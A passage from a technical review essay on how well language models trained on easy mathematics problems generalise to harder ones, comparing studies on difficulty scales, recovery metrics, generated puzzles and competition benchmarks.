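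Test questions in the pretraining data could inflate recovery. Hase and colleagues suspected from their results that one model, Qwen-72B, had trained on StrategyQA. If a model already knows the answers to the college questions, it only needs examples that get it to answer properly, and third-grade examples might do that nearly as well as college ones. SGR would then be high without any transfer of skill.

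In another test, this time with linear probes, Hase and colleagues compared easy and hard training sets of equal cost, assuming that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one. Training on easy questions gave the better score on hard tests more often than not. The researchers then added errors to the MMLU labels, at twice the rate for hard questions as for easy ones. Easy training scored higher once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. Experts make errors at that rate on some graduate-level questions, so easy training could be the better choice even where its recovery with perfect labels is well below 100%.

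### Finer steps in difficulty

A comparison of two or three broad groups says little about the shape of the decline. Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, gave each problem a continuous difficulty score so that they could vary the training and test difficulty separately. Their competition set has 3,975 problems, from the AMC 8, a contest for middle-school pupils, to the February round of the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament. The organisers publish results that show what share of contestants solved each problem. Ding and colleagues fitted an IRT model to these shares, with an extra term for guessing:

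P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Here c is the chance of guessing the answer, about 0.2 for a question with five options. On their final scale from 0 to 1, a problem about two people frosting cupcakes has a difficulty of 0.13. A problem about the greatest number of different integers in a 16 × 16 table, with at most four different integers in any row or column, has a difficulty of 0.78. The method assumes that contestants at a given level are equally able every year. Different contests are also hard to place on one scale, because a problem that half the tournament entrants solve is much harder than one that half the AMC 8 entrants solve. GSM8K has no comparable record of human results, so Ding and colleagues used language models' answers from a public leaderboard instead.

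They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a chat model from OpenAI, separately on each of seven difficulty bands. Each band held about 372 competition problems or 120 GSM8K problems. They compared each resulting model with one trained on the same number of problems of random difficulty. Results were best when training and test difficulty were similar. In both datasets, training only on the harder problems gave much worse results than training on the mixture. In a separate experiment with chess puzzles and a small model pretrained on chess games, the benefit extended to puzzles further from the training difficulty, so this range varies with the model and task.

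Ding and colleagues measure gains against a model trained on the random mixture, so a model trained on easy problems could do much better on hard ones than the untrained model and still count as a loss. They therefore show that matching the difficulty of training and test problems helps, but not that the gain from easy problems ever reaches zero. Their contour plots also look more precise than they are. They trained only once on each difficulty band and twice on the random mixture, and the plotted surface passes exactly through the measured points, so it reproduces any noise in them.

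Kordi and colleagues divided the questions most finely by difficulty, and they did compare each trained model with its untrained version. They covered six benchmarks, including GSM8K and MATH, and took their difficulty scores from the same leaderboard, where at least 4,354 models had answered each benchmark. The more elaborate IRT models they tried gave strange results, and one placed questions that no language model could answer in the middle of the difficulty scale. The simple Rasch model was more reliable. When they refitted it with a random quarter of the language models, the order of the questions barely changed (a rank correlation of at least 0.998). Newer language models left out of the fit also scored lower on the questions it rated harder.

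The researchers sorted each benchmark into ten equal-sized bins, numbered 0 to 9, with about 132 problems per bin for GSM8K and MATH. They then fine-tuned all of a model's weights on one bin, for five passes through the data, and tested the model on the other nine. They repeated this for every bin and for seven models: four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and three Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion. All seven were instruction-tuned, meaning their developers had already trained them to follow requests and answer questions. Each cell of the resulting heatmaps shows accuracy after training minus accuracy before.

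Across the benchmarks, the gains clustered where the training and test bins were close in difficulty. They shrank as the bins grew further apart, and in places fell below zero. After training on bin 0 of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did well on nearby bins but quickly got worse from bin 5 upwards. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles, training on the hardest bins also lowered scores on the easy ones. On ARC, training made almost no difference, so those results reveal little about the effect of distance.

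On GSM8K, the Qwen models showed moderate transfer between difficulty bins, while the Llama models showed none for most bins. Both families trained on the same problems in the same bins, so the width of the difficulty gap cannot explain the difference between them. Some other factor must matter at least as much as the width of the gap on this benchmark.

The leaderboard includes only level 5 of MATH, the hardest level, so all ten bins fall within one official difficulty level, and even bin 0 contains problems that most people would call hard. Fine-tuning on the solutions supplied with the dataset lowered every model's scores. Kordi and colleagues therefore had Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B attempt each problem many times, and replaced the supplied solution whenever an attempt was correct. The models presumably failed more often on the hardest problems, which would leave more of the harmful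 original solutions in the top bins. Harder bins would then differ from easier ones in their mix of solutions as well as in difficulty. Kordi and colleagues include MATH in their general finding but do not discuss its heatmap separately, and the MATH experiment seems to be their weakest evidence about mathematics.

They also capped each answer at 256 tokens during evaluation (a token is a word or part of a word), and a worked solution to a level 5 problem can easily run longer. The cap probably cuts off more solutions in the harder bins, and training that makes a model more concise could raise its score without improving its mathematics.

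### Where human and model difficulty disagree

Kordi and colleagues compared their scale with the human measures using rank correlation, which is 1 if two scales put the questions in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Most of the correlations were weaker than 0.3 in either direction. Mathematics produced both the strongest agreement and some of the weakest:

| Dataset | Human measure | Rank correlation with model difficulty | Pairs in the same order |
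|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Number of steps | 0.49 | about 67% |
| MATH, level 5 | Length of answer | 0.56 | about 70% |
| MATH, level 5 | Number of steps | −0.08 | about 47% |

The last column converts each correlation into the percentage of pairs in the same order, assuming normally distributed scores. Chance would put 50% of pairs in the same order, and even the higher correlations leave nearly a third reversed. The figure for answer length in MATH needs some caution because a caption elsewhere in the paper omits it from a list of moderate correlations.

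One GSM8K problem shows how two measures of difficulty can disagree. Lee keeps only sheep and geese, with 20 heads and 70 legs in total, and the question is how many are sheep. The solution needs only three steps: 20 × 2 = 40, 70 − 40 = 30, and 30 / 2 = 15. Hase and colleagues would class a problem with so few steps as easy. But Ding and colleagues, who base their scale on models' answers, rate it harder than about 90% of the set. The hard part is seeing that the animals have 30 more legs than 20 geese would, which the number of steps doesn't measure.

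Model difficulty does not always reflect how advanced a question is. One high-school question in the hardest bin of MMLU-Pro requires calculating how many voters a pollster must sample for a margin of error of at most 2.5% with 95% confidence. The formula gives 1,536.6, so the answer is 1,537, but 1,536 is also among the options. Two large models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, got it wrong. They may have known the statistics but rounded down. Both models also missed a question in a hardest bin that was meant for third-graders, about what happens to a rolling ball when it is pushed in the direction it is already moving. Training on harder statistics or physics might do little to help models answer either question.

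A model's failures can also depend on how the experimenter generates its answers. *Hard or Just Unreached?* looked at GSM8K and MATH problems that a model had failed in all six of its sampled attempts. Depending on the model and the dataset, the model solved between 10.3% and 22.9% of these when another method generated six attempts with the same amount of compute. This should affect a scale that pools thousands of models less than it affects one model's success rate, but the leaderboard tests all its models in much the same way, so they may fail some of the same problems that they could solve with another method.

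The problems tested from MATH are all level 5, and correlations tend to shrink when the range is narrow. The near-zero correlation for steps therefore does not show that human difficulty is meaningless on MATH. Steps and model difficulty could agree considerably better across levels 1 to 5.

Ding and colleagues report far closer agreement. They showed people pairs of GSM8K problems and asked which was harder, and the majority of five voters agreed with the model-based scale on 94% of the pairs, compared with 74% for ARC. But they had chosen the leaderboard models by searching for a subset whose ranking matched the human judgements, which built in some of the agreement. They also dropped pairs that the scale could not clearly separate, where disagreement is most likely. Models can therefore supply a difficulty scale that people recognise, but the lower correlations of Kordi and colleagues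 are a better guide to how closely models and people agree when nobody selects the models to match human judgements.

### Why the conclusions differ

The designs differ in nearly every respect that could matter:

| | Hase and colleagues | Ding and colleagues | Kordi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty scale | Mostly human labels | Contest results, or answers of selected models | Answers of thousands of models |
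| Groups | Two or three | Seven | Ten |
| Main models | Base | Chat | Instruction-tuned |
| Training in mathematics | 8 examples in the prompt, or fine-tuning on 160 | Fine-tuning on 120 or 372 | Fine-tuning on about 132 |
| Comparison | Untrained and hard-trained models | Model trained on mixed difficulty | Untrained model |

Whether easy training appears to work can depend on both the type of model and the comparison used. Suppose a base model solves 5% of the hard problems untrained, 24% after easy training and 28% after hard training. Easy training recovers 19/23, or 83%, of the gain from hard training, which looks excellent. Now suppose an instruction-tuned model solves 60% untrained, 58% after easy training and 62% after hard training. Easy training now looks harmful because it lowers the score by 2 points. In both cases, it falls 4 points short of hard training. The base model had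 much to learn about how to answer, which almost any examples could teach, whereas the instruction-tuned model had already learned this.

Instruction tuning alone does not guarantee a poor result, though. Hase and colleagues also tested a chat version of Llama-2-70b and describe their findings as robust across models. The result depends on how much room the untrained score leaves for improvement, and the type of model is only a rough guide to that.

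Kordi and colleagues present their results as a challenge to the earlier claims, but their heatmaps do not show recovery. Calculating recovery requires the score of a model trained on other problems from the test bin, and they left the diagonal blank because the training and test problems there are identical. Training on a neighbouring bin, such as bin 8 when testing on bin 9, could only approximate that score. A gain of zero far from the diagonal could mean either that easy training fails on hard problems or that fine-tuning on 132 problems does little for hard problems, whichever bin the training problems come from. The larger gains near the diagonal favour the first explanation, since a method that was equally useless everywhere would not produce them.

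The choice of difficulty scale could also reverse the conclusion, because a wide gap on one scale may be narrow on another. Suppose two groups of GSM8K problems are one standard deviation below and above the average number of steps. If the number of steps has a correlation of about 0.5 with the model scale, the groups average only half a standard deviation either side of the middle on that scale. In ten equal bins, a gap from the second bin to the ninth becomes a gap from the fourth to the seventh. If the correlation is near zero, the gap nearly vanishes and recovery should be close to 100% however badly models transfer. This may explain some of the high recovery that Hase and colleagues found.

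It probably doesn't explain all of it. They also split questions by their model-based measure, training on the easiest 30% and testing on the hardest 30%, and SGR stayed high. However, they could not use this measure on GSM8K because the smaller models did too poorly on the problems. We therefore don't know how switching to a model-based measure, with the rest of their design unchanged, would affect the results in mathematics.

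The number of groups probably matters less. Broad groups average results over a range of difficulty gaps, so they can hide a decline, but they cannot turn a loss into a gain on the same problems. Narrow groups give noisier results. If training changes the outcome on a fifth of the 132 problems in a bin, each cell has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, and Kordi and colleagues used only one random seed. A single negative cell is therefore weak evidence, but noise is much less likely to explain a band of gains along the diagonal in several benchmarks and models.

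Another possible cause is the written solutions. Easy GSM8K problems tend to have short solutions, and fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate their length and style as well as their mathematics. A model trained on two-step solutions may start to skip steps on problems that need eight. Its score would then fall as the gap widened even if its mathematical ability had not declined, and the gains would lie along the diagonal, as they do in the heatmaps. Examples in a prompt could have a similar effect, but they don't change the model's weights.

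RLVR should avoid this problem, because the model writes its own solutions. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* used GRPO to train models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH. Training on only the easier problems matched training on the full dataset at every level of difficulty, with about 45% as many training steps. That would be a recovery of about 100%, but neither kind of training brought reliable improvement on the hardest problems, so recovery there is close to zero divided by zero and is not a meaningful measure.

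### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would give every problem in one set both a human and a model difficulty score, then divide the set into ten bins by each score in turn. Each bin would need separate training and test problems so that models could also be tested at the difficulty they were trained on. The experimenters would train the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model, give the untrained versions a good prompt, and repeat each run with several seeds. They would also write all the solutions in one style and let the models finish their answers. For every pair of training and test bins, they would publish the untrained, easy-trained and hard-trained scores so that readers could compute the gain or the recovery.

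The full MATH dataset, with 12,500 problems, is about large enough for ten difficulty bins with 1,000 test problems each, which would leave 250 problems per bin for training. If training on hard problems adds 10 points of accuracy in a bin, recovery of 75% and recovery of 25% differ by 5 points, while the margin of error on a single score is about 3 points. Obtaining difficulty scores for levels 1 to 4 would require running many models on those problems, though the stability checks by Kordi and colleagues suggest that about a thousand models would be plenty. Memorisation would remain a problem, since MATH has been public since 2021. A smaller set of new problems, written after the models' training data ends, could serve as a check.

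If recovery stayed high across the bins on both scales while the instruction-tuned model's gain stayed near zero, the baseline would explain the conflict, and Hase and colleagues would be right about easy supervision. If recovery fell with distance on the model scale but stayed high on the human one, both groups would be right about their own scale. People could then supervise problems well above the level they can label, except those that are unusually hard for models. If recovery fell on both scales in both versions of the model, that would mean distance itself weakens transfer. The existing results seem to best fit a mixture of the first two outcomes, but the results in mathematics come from a few hundred hard GSM8K problems and one level of MATH.

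## Experiments on generated problems of adjustable complexity

A program can both write and mark mathematics problems. It fills a template with random names and numbers, computes the answer, and records how many steps the solution takes. An experimenter can then make the test problems harder than the training problems by any amount and generate as many as the experiment needs, whereas Kordi and colleagues had only small bins of exam questions. Because the problems are new, a model cannot have memorised their answers, although it has probably seen many problems of the same type. But a template covers only a narrow part of mathematics. Problems with more steps also usually have longer texts, so a model may fail on them because it loses track of the text rather than because it reasons badly.

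### Word problems with up to 18 steps

Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, trained small models on chains of school arithmetic. Each problem introduces people one after another and relates each person's quantity to somebody else's. In a two-step example, Joshua has 15 metres of rope, gets 14 more from Chris, and then has 5 metres more than Alex, so Alex has 15 + 14 − 5 = 24 metres. Harder problems add people to the chain but need no new idea. The researchers used GRPO on problems with one to five steps, generating 4,096 for each length, and then tested the models on 128 new problems at each length from 1 to 18. Two of the models were versions of Llama 3.2, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The untrained ("zero-shot") scores come from the same models before GRPO:

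| Steps | 1B untrained | 1B after GRPO | 3B untrained | 3B after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 39% | 90% | 75% | 98% |
| 6 | 16% | 87% | 70% | 98% |
| 8 | 18% | 71% | 59% | 95% |
| 10 | 5% | 60% | 62% | 94% |
| 11 to 18 | 3% | 27% | 44% | 87% |

The 3B model's accuracy falls from 98% at five steps to 87% at 11 to 18 steps, yet its gain over the untrained model rises from 23 points to 43. Transfer therefore appears to weaken with distance when measured by accuracy but to strengthen when measured by gain. The gain grows mainly because the untrained model already does well on short problems, which leaves little room for improvement. In log odds, the benefit of training shrinks slightly, from 2.8 at five steps to about 2.1 at 11 to 18. For the 1B model it barely changes, from 2.6 to about 2.5, even though the gain falls from 51 points to 24. Both models therefore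 come close to the uniform shift in ability described earlier, on problems up to three and a half times as long as any in training.

Mordig and colleagues did not train a model on the longer problems, so recovery is unknown, but it has a minimum because no model trained on them could score above 100%. At 11 to 18 steps, the 3B model gained 43 of the 56 points available, so its recovery was at least 77%. The minimum for the 1B model is only 25% (24 of 97 points), because nobody knows how well a model that small could do on these problems with any amount of training. Part of its gain may also come from better formatting, since it often broke the required format before training, while the 3B model seldom did.

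The same training helped Qwen3 0.6B far less, raising it from 20% to 28% at 11 to 18 steps, although it had plenty of room to improve. In the exam-question experiments, by contrast, the Llama models showed almost no transfer on GSM8K, while the Qwen models showed some. Those experiments used supervised fine-tuning and an earlier generation of Qwen, so the results don't conflict, but neither model family seems to transfer better in general.

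A second type of problem asks for the total of several people's possessions. The training problems involved 2 to 10 people, and the test problems involved up to 19. Before training, the 1B model solved 2% of the problems with 11 people and 0% (rounded) of those with 16 or more. After training, it solved 93% and 53%, respectively. A score of zero on hard problems before training is therefore weak evidence that training on easy ones cannot help, at least when the hard problems only require more of the same steps.

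Supervised fine-tuning generalised less well than GRPO. It sometimes reduced accuracy on long problems to below the untrained level for the totals and for knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which the solver must work out which islanders always lie and which always tell the truth, but not for the chain problems. Mordig and colleagues attribute this to overfitting or memorisation. For the totals, another possible cause is the format of the supplied solutions, which show the whole sum on one line, as in 2 + 5 + 7 + 4 + 6 = 24, with no running total. A model that copies this format may add five numbers correctly but not nineteen. Under GRPO, a model can instead keep whatever way of writing out the sum earns the reward. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers updated all the weights under GRPO but only a small set of added weights under supervised fine-tuning.

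The order of the training problems made no consistent difference. Mordig and colleagues tried five schedules, including random order, easiest first and hardest first, with the same number of updates in each. At ten steps, the 1B model scored 60% with random order and 63% with easiest first, and the 3B model scored 94% with both. All five schedules stopped at the same maximum difficulty, so the experiment did not test moving on to harder problems as a model improves.

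### Whether errors accumulate at a constant rate

Because the number of steps is known, these scores can test the simplest account of compounding errors, in which every step succeeds independently with the same probability. Doubling the number of steps should then square the accuracy. Based on the five-step scores, the 1B model should reach 81% at ten steps and the 3B model 96%. The 3B model scored 94%, close to the prediction, but the 1B model scored 60%, and a 21-point shortfall is too large to be chance with 128 problems at each length.

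The 3B model also scores lower on longer problems than a constant error rate per step predicts. It made only five to seven errors on the 640 test problems with one to five steps. At that rate it should score about 95% on problems with 11 to 18 steps, but it scored 87%. A mix of easier and harder problems at each length cannot explain either shortfall, because it would make accuracy fall more slowly than a constant rate predicts. The chance of an error per step must therefore rise as the problems get longer.

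Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, attribute the decline in accuracy on longer tasks to small, ever-present errors in attention, the mechanism by which a language model selects the earlier symbols that matter for the next one. In their account, the same flaw affects every symbol, so its effects add up in one direction, and the typical size of the total error grows in proportion to the length of the task. The model writes a wrong symbol once the total crosses a threshold, so accuracy stays close to 100% on short tasks and then falls steeply as they get longer. They tested three models from 2025 on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list and solving the Tower of Hanoi, using about 200,000 prompts. Assuming independent errors at a constant rate did not fit their results well, which agrees with what Hou and colleagues found on other artificial tasks.

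Their formula has two adjustable numbers: a noise rate r, and the number q of directions in which the error can point, which is roughly the number of wrong symbols that compete with the right one. When q is 2, the formula simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

where c is the length of the task. Neither team applied it to the word problems, but it follows the 1B model's scores fairly closely if r is 1/70:

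| Steps | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 to 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 90% | 87% | 74% | 71% | 59% | 60% | 27% |
| Constant error rate, matched at 5 steps | 90% | 88% | 86% | 84% | 83% | 81% | 74% |
| Accumulating error with a threshold | 94% | 86% | 76% | 67% | 58% | 50% | 30% |

A constant rate that matched the score at ten steps would give 77% at five steps and 48% at 11 to 18, so no constant rate fits the whole curve. Extrapolating from short problems can therefore produce large errors. For the 1B model, extrapolating from the score at five steps gives 74% at 11 to 18 steps, nearly three times its actual score.

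A good fit does not establish the mechanism, because other processes, such as difficulty finding the right sentence in a long problem, might produce a similar curve. Raju and Netrapalli obtained comparable fits by assuming that errors grow only with the square root of the length, although the values of q were then larger and harder to interpret. Their formula also deviated systematically from the data in some cases and failed completely in one, which they attributed to additional effects.

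Some evidence suggests that long inputs are a problem in themselves. *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) tested models on networks of 50 to 2,000 points. A language model trained on small networks got sharply worse as the networks grew, even on tasks that only require reading off a local feature and so involve hardly any chain of reasoning in which errors could compound. A model with added components for representing networks maintained its average performance much better, but still declined steadily on tasks where solution length matters. Part of the decline in text-only models may therefore come from how they take in a large problem, and a different design can reduce that part.

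Writing out the steps doesn't always help models with longer problems either. Tong and colleagues generated logic problems in which models had to decide whether a statement was true. They trained some models to write a proof first and others to answer immediately. The training statements had proofs up to the median length, and the test statements had longer ones. The proof-writing models usually did better on varied problems with fairly short proofs. But they did up to 50 points worse on a narrow family of problems with very long proofs, based on the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole holds at least two). They gave fewer wrong answers but often didn't finish their proofs. These models learned by imitating finished proofs, so models that develop their own working under RLVR may behave differently.

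### Longer problems and different problems

Harder word problems are only longer, but harder competition problems often require a different method as well. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) separated these two kinds of difficulty in *OMEGA*. They wrote 40 templates covering arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry and logic puzzles, each with numbered levels of complexity. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on 1,000 problems at a time and tested it on three kinds of harder problem: more complex versions of the training problems, problems that combine two skills trained separately, and problems that look familiar but can't be solved with the familiar method.

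Results on the first kind varied widely. On logic puzzles, where the model started at about 30%, training on levels 1 and 2 raised its score by 61 points at those levels and by 53 points on more complex puzzles. In geometry, where it started below 15%, it gained 31 points at the trained levels but only 8 beyond them. Its accuracy at finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers rose from 6% to 10% at level 3. At level 5 it stayed at 3%, even when the researchers trained the model on levels 1 to 4.

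Sun, Hu and colleagues conclude that the benefit of reinforcement learning levels off as complexity rises. The common-divisor results are weak evidence for this. If the test used 100 problems per level, as their tests of leading models did, the rise from 6% to 10% amounts to four problems and could be chance. At scores this low, even a real improvement in ability would change the score by only a few percentage points. The complexity of these problems also depends on the size of the answer, which is only loosely related to the work required. One example asks for the common divisor of 3,450 and 24,380, which takes only two divisions, because dividing the larger number by the smaller leaves 230, and 230 divides 3,450 exactly. Levels are also not comparable across templates, so a one-level gap may be wider in geometry than in logic. The contrast between logic and geometry is much larger than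 any likely noise, but it could reflect the width of the gap, the subject, or how much of each subject the model saw in pretraining.

Training on two separate skills usually raised the model's score on problems requiring both by a few points at most. The gains on the separate skills could be much larger. On a problem about rotated polygons, for example, the score rose by nearly 70 points from 13%. A model trained on common divisors of whole numbers and on the roots of polynomials did not improve at finding common divisors of polynomials. The two best pairs gained 7.5 and 15 points, but these gains mostly shrank or vanished when the researchers replaced one or both skills with a related one. Weak component skills may explain some of the failures. Training on pattern matching raised the model's score only from 6% to 22%, and a model that is weak at one skill will seldom solve a problem that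 requires it, even if the model can combine the skills.

A counting problem illustrates the third kind. In training, the model counts the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's, which it can do by listing cases according to how often c appears. In the test, it must count the words of length n that can be made from three different letters, with n − 1 copies of each. Listing cases quickly becomes unmanageable as n grows, but the only words ruled out are the three that repeat a single letter n times, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

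On most of these problems, the model scored close to zero both before and after training. The only clear improvement was 10 points, on variants simple enough for the old method to work. A small benefit would be hard to detect when the untrained model scores near zero, so the failures alone don't prove that nothing transferred. The matrix rank result is more informative. Training raised the score on ordinary problems by 56 points but lowered it from 70% to 40% on problems that called for a different approach. The model had apparently learned to apply the trained method even where another would have worked better.

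A change of notation can also block transfer. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) used planning problems where the task is to find the shortest possible total time when some steps can run in parallel. The answer is the duration of the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. In one example about mowing a lawn, this chain takes 85 minutes, whereas doing all the steps one after another would take 90. They wrote each problem in ordinary English, as a graph (a list of which steps lead to which) and as computer code, with the same solution in all three versions.

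Every method used to train Qwen models on 802 problems of low complexity, measured by the number of steps and links, improved performance on more complex problems in the same notation, except the plainest form of supervised fine-tuning. GRPO produced the largest gains, but accuracy still declined as complexity rose. When only the notation changed, training on graphs or code brought little or no reliable improvement on the English versions and sometimes lowered performance. On problems in English, one model trained only on graphs tended to add up the times of all the steps. It could find the longest chain in a graph but did not recognise that the English text described one.

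These results suggest that the number of steps is a poor measure of the difficulty gap when the method or notation also changes. *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar divide in leading models without any extra training. On networks of 10 points, the best models answered at least 97.8% of textbook problems correctly but still made substantial errors on less familiar problems about networks of the same size. Some of the difference may come from the textbook problems having appeared so often in pretraining, and problems can differ in this way without differing in length.

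### The dispute over collapse

The best-known experiment with adjustable problems comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested models that write out long working before they answer, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It used four kinds of puzzle, including the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing, in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be together. The team increased the size of each puzzle and recorded 25 attempts per model at each size. Accuracy declined gradually and then collapsed to almost zero at a size that depended on the model. Because the experiment involved no training, it measures how accuracy changes with complexity but not the gain from training on easy problems or the recovery.

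Two other findings suggested that the collapse was more than an accumulation of small errors. As the puzzles approached the critical size, the models wrote out less reasoning, although they were mostly far below the output limit. They also failed at about the same size on the Tower of Hanoi whether or not the prompt included a complete algorithm for solving it. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, took the results as further evidence that even the latest reasoning models cannot reliably reason beyond their training distribution.

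Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, blamed the experiment's design. The River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs have no solution when the boat holds three, yet the models received zeros for them. In the Tower of Hanoi, some models broke off their long lists of moves "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, though there were few trials.

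The objection about River Crossing is correct but limited, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves to solve. The output limit explains even less. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows 12 disks in Tower of Hanoi, but the models began to fail at 8 disks, which take 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that the models chose to stop early. The programs show that the models could produce the method, but they may have recalled it, since it is a standard textbook example. Writing a program also doesn't show that a model could carry out each move itself.

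Accumulated slips can account for much of the collapse. In the 10-disk puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first mistake around move 100. If the error rate per move were constant and half of all attempts contained a mistake by that point, the model would succeed 81% of the time with 5 disks, 41% with 7, 17% with 8 and 3% with 9, which also looks like a collapse when plotted against the number of disks. The real curve is steeper, since the model was almost perfect with 5 disks. Raju and Netrapalli predict this kind of plateau followed by a rapid fall, and they explicitly present their account as an alternative to a "collapse of reasoning". It also explains why supplying the algorithm didn't help, because a model that has been given the method can still slip while applying it.

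A fixed error rate per move doesn't explain everything, though. With 12 disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50, earlier than with 10 disks. The shrinking amount of working also suggests that models sometimes give up on long calculations. Sun, Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern in DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers to matrix-rank problems. From level 1 to level 7, the share of the working devoted to actual calculation fell from about 65% to under 40%, and guesses about the answer replaced it. The calculations the model did carry out became more accurate, so its accuracy on these problems fell partly because it avoided the work. Training might correct that more easily than a basic inability.

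The effect persists in newer models. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro on nine puzzles of adjustable difficulty. It again reports that performance on the Tower of Hanoi collapses sharply once the solution exceeds a certain length. It also notes that each extra disk doubles that length, so small errors compound rapidly.

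Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, designed a test that keeps early mistakes from carrying over. A hidden formula consists of many terms, each built from a few zeros and ones, and its output depends on whether an odd or even number of terms equal one. The model receives a correct list of the first terms and a set of new examples, and must cancel the effect of the known terms to identify the next one. Every step uses the same idea, and the researchers score only the step the model is given. Without tools, success at this step collapsed in both small and leading models as the list of known terms grew, though the small models failed at shorter lists.

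Errors can still compound within a single step, even though the model always starts from a correct list, because later steps require long calculations. On average, about half of the known terms are active in each example, so with 100 known terms, the model has to work out about 50 of them for every example before it can look for the next term.

When the models could write and run code, the collapse largely disappeared, even in small models. Models do collapse when they calculate by hand, but a problem that is merely longer may be hardly any harder for a model that can write the method as a program and run it. The failures on combined skills, new methods and unfamiliar notation have other causes, so faster or more reliable calculation would not necessarily remove them.

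## Competition problems and the difficulty of the training set

Contest problems written by people take several steps, and some of those steps need an idea. Generated problems can separate these two kinds of difficulty. In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how much fine-tuning improves a model's performance at each difficulty level of the 30 questions in the 2024 AIME. They started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with 32 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on DeepSeek-R1 solutions with correct final answers. These solutions are long, and R1 often checks and corrects its own work in them. The researchers varied the number, length, topic and source of the solutions, but not the difficulty of the problems, so their results don't show whether easier or harder training problems would help the model solve harder questions.

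### Four tiers of one examination

Sun, Zhou and colleagues sorted the questions by how well models of early 2025 did on them. The model solved the 4 easy questions more than half the time before any fine-tuning. The 10 medium questions are those that it solved more than half the time after fine-tuning on about 1,000 solutions. On the 4 "extremely hard" questions the models scored below 10%, and the 12 left over make up the hard tier. These are the scores by number of training solutions, usually from eight attempts at each question:

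| Training solutions | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extremely hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| 100 | 41% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| 500 | 97% | 83% | 11% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 93% | 28% | 1% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 93% | 39% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 98% | 52% | 0% |
| 20,000 | 97% | 94% | 49% | 0% |
| About 1 million (OpenThinker2, a public model) | 100% | 98% | 65% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 itself | 100% | 99% | 78% | 9% |

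The large gain on the medium tier is partly due to selection, because the tier consists of the questions on which a small amount of fine-tuning works. But selection doesn't explain all of it, since the researchers used two public models to define the tier and then trained new ones, which also scored about 90%.

The topic of the training problems hardly mattered on the medium tier, where a thousand solutions to calculus problems worked as well as a thousand in algebra or geometry. The source of the solutions mattered a great deal. A public model trained on Gemini's solutions scored 59%, while one trained on R1's solutions to the same questions scored 91%. The model apparently knew the necessary mathematics already and had to learn to work through problems at length. A hundred solutions were too few to teach this, and training on them cut the score on the easy questions from 72% to 41%.

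Sun, Zhou and colleagues report that accuracy on the hard tier rises with the logarithm of the number of solutions and levels off at about 65%. A logarithmic law would add the same number of points with every doubling, but in their own runs the gain shrank from 17 points (500 to 1,000 solutions) to 10 (1,000 to 2,000) and 4 (5,000 to 10,000), and accuracy then fell by 3 points from 10,000 to 20,000. The 65% comes from OpenThinker2 alone. Its predecessor, trained on about 114,000 solutions, scored 48%. The plateau may also come from R1, the source of the solutions, which fails on the hard tier more than a fifth of the time.

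Much of the paper's contrast between a sudden leap on the medium tier and a gradual climb on the hard one disappears in log odds. Training on a thousand solutions raises the log odds of success by about 3.2 on the easy tier, 4.5 on the medium and 3.7 on the hard. Selection inflates the medium figure, and the hard figure depends on a single success in 96 attempts before training. A single shift in ability of about 3.5 log-odds units could account for all three increases, since it would raise the success rate well above 50% on the medium questions but leave it below 50% on the hard ones.

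The scores alone, even with the zeros in the last column, can't show that the extremely hard tier is different in kind. The models trained on 1,000 solutions solved an extremely hard question once in 128 attempts, or about 0.8% of the time. On the hard tier, going from 1,000 to 10,000 solutions adds about one unit of log odds. The same gain on the extremely hard tier would raise the success rate to about 2%, so we would expect less than one success in the 32 attempts at each size.

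### Where a solution breaks

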